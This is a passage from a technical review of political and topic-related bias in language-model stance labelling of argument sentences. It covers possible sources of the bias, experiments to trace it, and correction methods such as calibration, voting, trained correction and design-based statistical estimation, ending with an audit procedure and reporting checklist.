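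On law and order, the preference data were clearly more opposed than the pre-training data, so preference training is a possible source of a lean against the death penalty. But before any post-training, the model already favoured the same sides as the finished versions, and the correlation between data and model rose only from 0.91 in late pre-training to 0.96 after supervised fine-tuning.

Earlier research by David Rozado, which Triedman and Shmatikov cite, found instead that models were relatively unbiased before post-training and leaned left afterwards. Part of the disagreement may come from the difficulty of questioning models before post-training. They often fail to follow instructions at that stage, and inconsistent answers can make a model with a preference seem neutral.

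Training for other qualities can also have political side effects. *IssueBench* cites work by Fulay and colleagues in which models trained to be truthful tended to become more left-leaning. It could not determine whether truthfulness training, fairness training or something else explains its own results. A general shift to the left, like left-leaning pre-training data, would have difficulty explaining the findings on abortion and gun control.

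Some models also learn to avoid taking sides. Claude Opus 4 refused to choose a position on legal abortion 37.8% of the time. A model that applied this caution to classification would label arguments "neutral", as the smaller models did with tweets about abortion, but it would not label neutral sentences as opposition. The caution may not extend to classification, since Opus 4 stopped refusing once the prompt contained arguments, even balanced ones.

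A general tendency to agree also fits the results poorly. When the prompt contained no arguments, all five models that completed the full *MILLSTONE* test chose the "pro" position on most issues, from 57.7% of issues for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 78.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. If the same tendency affected stance labels, NF would be the most common error on most topics, but NA was the most common on six of the eight.

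### Experiments that could decide

The most informative experiment would be to run the UKP sentences through successive versions of one model with public training data, such as OLMo 3 7B. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison to find the origin of the effects they observed. If the version without post-training already leans against the death penalty and for marijuana legalisation, the lean comes from pre-training or from the sentences. If the lean first appears after fine-tuning or preference training, it comes from post-training.

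The early version may not answer a direct question reliably, so the experimenter should compare the probabilities each version assigns to "for" and "against" after the same sentence. A few worked examples in the prompt, balanced between the labels, would help the early version use the right format. The test should focus on sentences that contain no argument, because a small model may miss many arguments for reasons unrelated to a lean.

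With public data, the experimenter could also count documents for and against each UKP topic instead of relying on areas as broad as law and order. People should label a sample of those documents, since a language model could introduce the bias under investigation. The experimenter could then check whether the model leans furthest on the topics with the most one-sided documents. With only eight topics, the correlation would have to be at least 0.71 to be statistically significant, so it would be worth adding more.

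A correlation would not establish the cause. A stronger test would continue training two copies of the model, one on extra documents supporting the death penalty and the other on documents opposing it, with both sets matched in length and style. If the copies then labelled neutral sentences about the death penalty differently but agreed on the minimum wage, the training documents must have caused the difference. Triedman and Shmatikov cite earlier work by Feng and colleagues in which further training on partisan text changed models' political outputs, so the method is practical.

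An experimenter can change a closed model's expressed stance without changing the sentence it is classifying. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues changed models' stances by describing the user as liberal or conservative before asking a question. The resulting difference ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. An experimenter could add the same descriptions to a classification prompt and measure both the model's stance and its labels.

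If the opinion shifted but the labels did not, the model's own stance would be an unlikely cause of the lean. If both shifted, the stance might be responsible, but the model might also be choosing labels to suit the user. Comparing models that disagree without any such description would help separate these possibilities. In *MILLSTONE*, for instance, Claude 3.5 Haiku always favoured school uniforms and Claude Opus 4 mostly opposed them. If models' own stances determine their labels, a current pair that disagrees in a similar way should make errors in opposite directions on neutral sentences about uniforms.

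## Correcting the labels and deciding whether to use them

A remedy can raise accuracy without reducing a model's lean on a topic, so an auditor should check the direction of the remaining errors as well as their number. New instructions and voting are easy to try, but there is little evidence that they remove a lean. Calibration and trained correction target the lean directly, but they need label probabilities or training data. Statistical correction can produce accurate totals without changing individual labels.

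### Instructions to set attitudes aside

In 2024, Li and colleagues instructed models to set aside attitudes towards the target. This barely reduced target preference bias on the SemEval tweets, from 22.6 to 21.9 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 17.6 to 16.4 for Llama 2 70B. Four worked examples with reasoning cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's bias to 13.5 but raised Llama 2's to 27.6.

General requests for fairness have not worked much better since. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) had models choose between countries' views of historical events, then added a request to be unbiased and avoid stereotypes. GPT-4o-mini's choices changed by less than 2%. Qwen2.5 72B's preference for China fell by 8.6%, and Llama 4 Maverick's preference for the UK fell by 7.6%.

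Naming the specific bias in the prompt may work better. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tested models that grade other models' answers. A prompt that described authority bias, the tendency to trust answers that cite an authority, raised Gemma 4 26B's score on a test of that bias from 0.510 to 0.748. A different method, in which the model criticised its own first verdict and judged again, raised its accuracy on a test of bias related to answer length from 0.764 to 0.916.

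A stance prompt could similarly warn that models often mistake neutral sentences about the death penalty for opposition. Nobody appears to have tested such a warning on stance labels. The model might overcorrect and label real arguments against the death penalty "no argument", which would replace NA errors with AN errors. The auditor therefore has to check recall on both sides before adopting the warning, especially since no prompt in *Two Wrongs, No Right* helped all three models.

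### Voting over several prompts

Pietroń and colleagues combined each model's answers to their four prompts in three ways. A simple vote picks the most common label, and ties are broken at random. A tiebreak vote instead settles ties using the model's ratings of its own certainty, from 0 to 100. A weighted vote adds up these ratings for each label and picks the label with the highest total. On the UKP corpus, the simple vote improved on a single prompt by an average of 4.4 percentage points, the tiebreak vote by 4.5 and the weighted vote by 2.4. Unreliable ratings hurt the weighted vote, as the 3-billion-parameter Llama model often gave a certainty of 0 to answers that were better than guesses.

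The tiebreak vote raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 78.0% to 80.4% and gpt-oss-120b's from 77.2% to 82.1%. Part of gpt-oss-120b's gain came from outvoting its two faulty runs. Compared with its other runs, the vote improved accuracy by only about 3 points. Dropping P2, the prompt with the long theses, slightly lowered both models' accuracy after voting.

Voting across prompts removes errors that differ between them, but not a bias they all share. Suppose four prompts each label the same 100 neutral sentences, and all four wrongly label the same 15 "against". Each prompt also makes ten errors of its own, five in each direction, on sentences the other three label correctly.

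| | One prompt | Vote of four |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral sentences labelled "against" | 20 | 15 |
| Neutral sentences labelled "for" | 5 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 85% |
| Asymmetry index | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The vote improves accuracy by ten points, but all the remaining errors favour the same side. Pietroń and colleagues did not report the topic leans of the voted labels, so their accuracy gains do not show that voting reduced any lean. Adding a reversed thesis to the vote would offset a preference for the word "against", but not a topic prior. Adding other models would help only if their leans differ.

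### Calibration with random words

Calibration estimates what a model would answer without a meaningful text and removes that preference from its answers. Fei and colleagues used their random-word test for domain-label bias to do this. They divided each label's probability by its average probability for the random texts:

score(label) = P(label | sentence) / P(label | random words)

The corrected label is the one with the highest score. For the choice between "for" and "against", the division subtracts an estimate of the topic term from the model's log-odds, so it targets the lean directly. As in the test, each topic needs its own random words.

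The table applies the formula to an invented neutral sentence about the death penalty, which the model labels "against". In case 1 the model assigns a side to random words, and in case 2 it identifies them as nonsense.

| Label | Sentence | Random words, case 1 | Score, case 1 | Random words, case 2 | Score, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 5.00 |
| Against | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 6.25 |
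| No argument | 0.40 | 0.25 | 1.60 | 0.90 | 0.44 |

In case 1, calibration correctly changes the label to "no argument". In case 2, which is more likely with a capable model, calibration leaves the label as "against" and makes "no argument" almost impossible to choose. That would cause a very large number of errors on a corpus where more than half of the sentences have no argument.

A safer version leaves "no argument" at 0.40 and uses the scores only to divide the remaining 0.60 between "for" and "against". In case 2, "for" gets 0.27 and "against" gets 0.33, so the chosen label is "no argument". An auditor would have to check this version against hand-made labels before relying on it.

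Fei and colleagues report that calibration improved macro-F1 by an average of 20% for GPT-J and 18% for GPT-3. The benefit was smaller for a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. On three collections of tweets, calibration raised GPT-3's score by 14.4 points when the prompt had no task instruction, but raised the instruction-trained version's score by only 4.0 points when the prompt included one.

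Later evidence on calibration is mixed. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) reports that *Beyond Performance* found substantial label bias remaining after calibration. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) compared several corrections on tasks that require a numerical score. One of them, abbreviated DC, appears to be the same calibration method. It lowered a Llama model's rank correlation with the reference scores from 0.27 to 0.17 on one task and hardly affected a Qwen model. Calibration also needs label probabilities, which some paid services do not provide.

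### A trained correction network

FACTUAL, developed by Li and colleagues, uses labelled examples to train RoBERTa, a small language model, to correct the large model's labels. RoBERTa's input is the text along with the large model's label and explanation. The training data include altered copies of each example, some with different wording and tone but the same stance, and others with the stance reversed.

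The FACTUAL results are the best evidence that a remedy can shrink a topic-related bias. On the SemEval tweets, target preference bias with worked examples alone was 13.5 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 27.6 for Llama 2. FACTUAL reduced it to 7.7 and 5.5, or to 11.8 and 12.1 without the altered copies. The measure is based on RStd, so it does not show which side the remaining bias favours.

On VAST, the paper gives GPT-3.5 Turbo's bias with worked examples as 8.4 in one table and 18.4 in others, so FACTUAL's 7.0 could be a small or a large improvement.

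The network may not transfer well to new topics. When Li and colleagues trained it on other targets and tested it on legal abortion, GPT-3.5 Turbo's macro-F1 fell from 72.8% with worked examples alone to 68.8%, although Llama 2's rose from 66.1% to 72.5%.

Training on the topic itself takes a lot of labels. SemEval has 933 labelled tweets on legal abortion, which the researchers divided between training, validation and testing. The network also learns the annotators' mistakes, so if crowd workers overlooked criticism of the death penalty, a network trained on their labels would too.

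### Correcting the totals

A researcher who needs only the proportions of "for" and "against" can correct them without changing the labels. Suppose a collection has 500 arguments for a policy and 500 against. The model's recall is 60% on "for" and 90% on "against". It correctly labels 300 arguments "for" and wrongly labels another 50 "for", so it reports 35% instead of 50%. In general:

reported share = true share × recall on "for" + (1 − true share) × (1 − recall on "against")

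*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for the true share, which gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true share = (reported share + recall on "against" − 1) / (recall on "for" + recall on "against" − 1)

In the example, that is (0.35 − 0.10) / (0.60 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.25 / 0.50 = 50%. The total is now right, although the model still mislabels 250 of the 1,000 arguments.

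The recalls must be estimated from hand-labelled texts and must hold for the rest of the collection. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the labelled texts and the rest may have different proportions of each label as long as the recalls are the same. A hand-labelled sample from an older collection can therefore still be useful after opinion has shifted.

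Using recalls from another topic is risky because a topic-dependent lean makes recalls differ between topics. If the researcher borrowed recalls of 80% on both sides, the formula would give 25%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 35%. If the recalls came from a topic with the opposite lean, with 90% on "for" and 60% on "against", the formula would give −10%, which is impossible.

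The denominator, known as Youden's J, determines how much the formula magnifies such errors. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which Mistral Large graded two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that used one set of recalls for both models put it 33.0 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Fiedler compared models rather than topics, but the formula would magnify the same kind of mismatch between topics.

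With three labels, the researcher needs nine rates per topic to describe how often the model gives each label to sentences with each gold label. Lee and colleagues simulated a similar correction with six categories, 1,000 items and 200 hand-labelled examples. For a category that truly contained 250 items, the raw estimate averaged 312 and the corrected estimate averaged 265, but the corrected estimate had about five times the standard error.

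### Sampling from the collection itself

Design-based supervised learning is a more general method, which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*. People label a random sample of the collection in which every text had a known chance of selection. The researcher then uses the sample to correct the model's predictions:

corrected value = prediction + (human label − prediction) / chance of selection

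The second term applies only to texts in the sample. In the example with 1,000 arguments, suppose people label 200, so each argument has a 0.2 chance of selection. A typical sample has 100 arguments for the policy and 100 against. The model misses 40 of the arguments for the policy and wrongly labels 10 of those against it "for", so it counts 30 too few. Each sampled argument represents five, so the correction adds 150 to the model's 350 and gives the true total of 500.

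The method is valid however biased the model is, because the sample comes from the collection under study. It also works when the researcher relates the labels to other variables, such as the source or date of a text. Correction matters even when the classifier is accurate. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, uncorrected labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time.

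The table compares the methods for a much larger collection with the same proportions and recalls, when people label 200 arguments.

| Method | Expected estimate of "for" | 95% margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Model's labels alone | 35% | near zero, but around the wrong value |
| Correction with recalls | 50% | ±11.3 |
| Hand labels alone | 50% | ±6.9 |
| Design-based, with the model's labels as predictions | 50% | ±6.6 |
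| Design-based, with predictions fitted to the sample | 50% | ±5.9 |

With a classifier this weak, most of the information comes from the 200 hand labels, and using recalls to correct the model's labels gives a worse estimate than ignoring the model. Lee and colleagues calculated that if recall is the same on both sides, it has to be above about 85% for this correction to beat hand labels alone, even on an evenly divided topic. None of the seven models they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between AI answers, was accurate enough.

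The hand labels can be wrong too. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) extends the method to samples in which an expert rechecks only some of the labels. The expert can focus on texts the annotators disagreed about, but texts they agreed on must also have a known chance of review. In the paper's experiments, the extended method reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using only the expert's labels, provided the other labels were informative.

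### Single labels or totals

Correcting the totals does not help a search tool that shows individual arguments, because each label has to be right. The UKP sample on the death penalty has 609 arguments against it and 1,141 neutral sentences. If a model labelled 85% of those arguments and 17% of the neutral sentences "against", a search for opposing arguments would return about 518 real ones and 194 sentences with no argument.

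Studies that compare topics need only the totals for each stance, but each topic needs its own correction. Suppose arguments on two topics are evenly divided, and the model's recall is 60% for supporting arguments and 90% for opposing ones on one topic, and the reverse on the other. The measured shares of supporting arguments would then differ by 30 points. Comparisons over time within one topic are safer if the recalls stay the same, although with a J of 0.5 a ten-point change in opinion would appear as five points.

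### A decision procedure

1. **Decide what the labels are for.** Write down whether the work needs single labels or totals, and how large an error would change its conclusion.
2. **Label a random sample for each topic.** Two people should label it without seeing the model's answers, and a third should settle disagreements and recheck some agreements.
3. **Measure the lean.** Compare recall on both sides and calculate the asymmetry index for neutral sentences.
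4. **Try the cheap remedies.** Choose a prompt, vote or calibration on one half of the sample and measure the remaining lean on the other half.
5. **Correct the totals or review the labels.** Use the design-based method for totals, and send doubtful sentences to people if single labels matter.
6. **Repeat the check** whenever the model, prompt or type of text changes.

*Two Wrongs, No Right* recommends checking at least 50 to 100 labelled texts, spread across the labels. A sample of that size can reveal errors as large as those on the abortion tweets, but is too small to reveal a ten-point lean. The table shows the margins of error when recall is about 70% on both sides. The last column shows how many random death-penalty sentences are needed to find that many "for" arguments, since one in eight sentences is a "for" argument.

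| Arguments per side | Margin for one recall (points) | Margin for the gap between recalls (points) | Sentences to draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±12.7 | ±18.0 | 400 |
| 100 | ±9.0 | ±12.7 | 800 |
| 200 | ±6.4 | ±9.0 | 1,600 |
| 400 | ±4.5 | ±6.4 | 3,200 |

Drawing more heavily from sentences that the model labels "for" would reduce the work, as long as the auditor records each sentence's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly. Sentences from the same web page tend to be similar, so these margins are somewhat too narrow. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handled a similar problem by repeatedly resampling whole papers rather than individual comparisons. An auditor can resample whole web pages in the same way.

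People should review sentences whose label changes with the prompt or the wording of the topic. On topics where the model is known to favour one label, such as "against" on the death penalty, they should also review the sentences given that label and a random sample of the rest. Reviewing only the "against" labels would remove NA errors, where a sentence is wrongly labelled "against", but leave AN errors, where an "against" sentence gets another label, so the totals could end up biased the other way.

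A report based on the labels should include:

- the model version, the exact prompt and the thesis for each topic;
- the size of each hand-labelled sample and how the auditor drew it;
- a table of human labels against model labels for each topic;
- the raw and corrected totals, with confidence intervals and the correction method;
- the results with borderline sentences counted both ways.

If the corrected interval is still too wide to support the conclusion, the researcher should label more texts by hand or make a weaker claim. If J is close to zero on a topic, the model's labels add almost no information there, and the researcher should use the hand-labelled sample instead.
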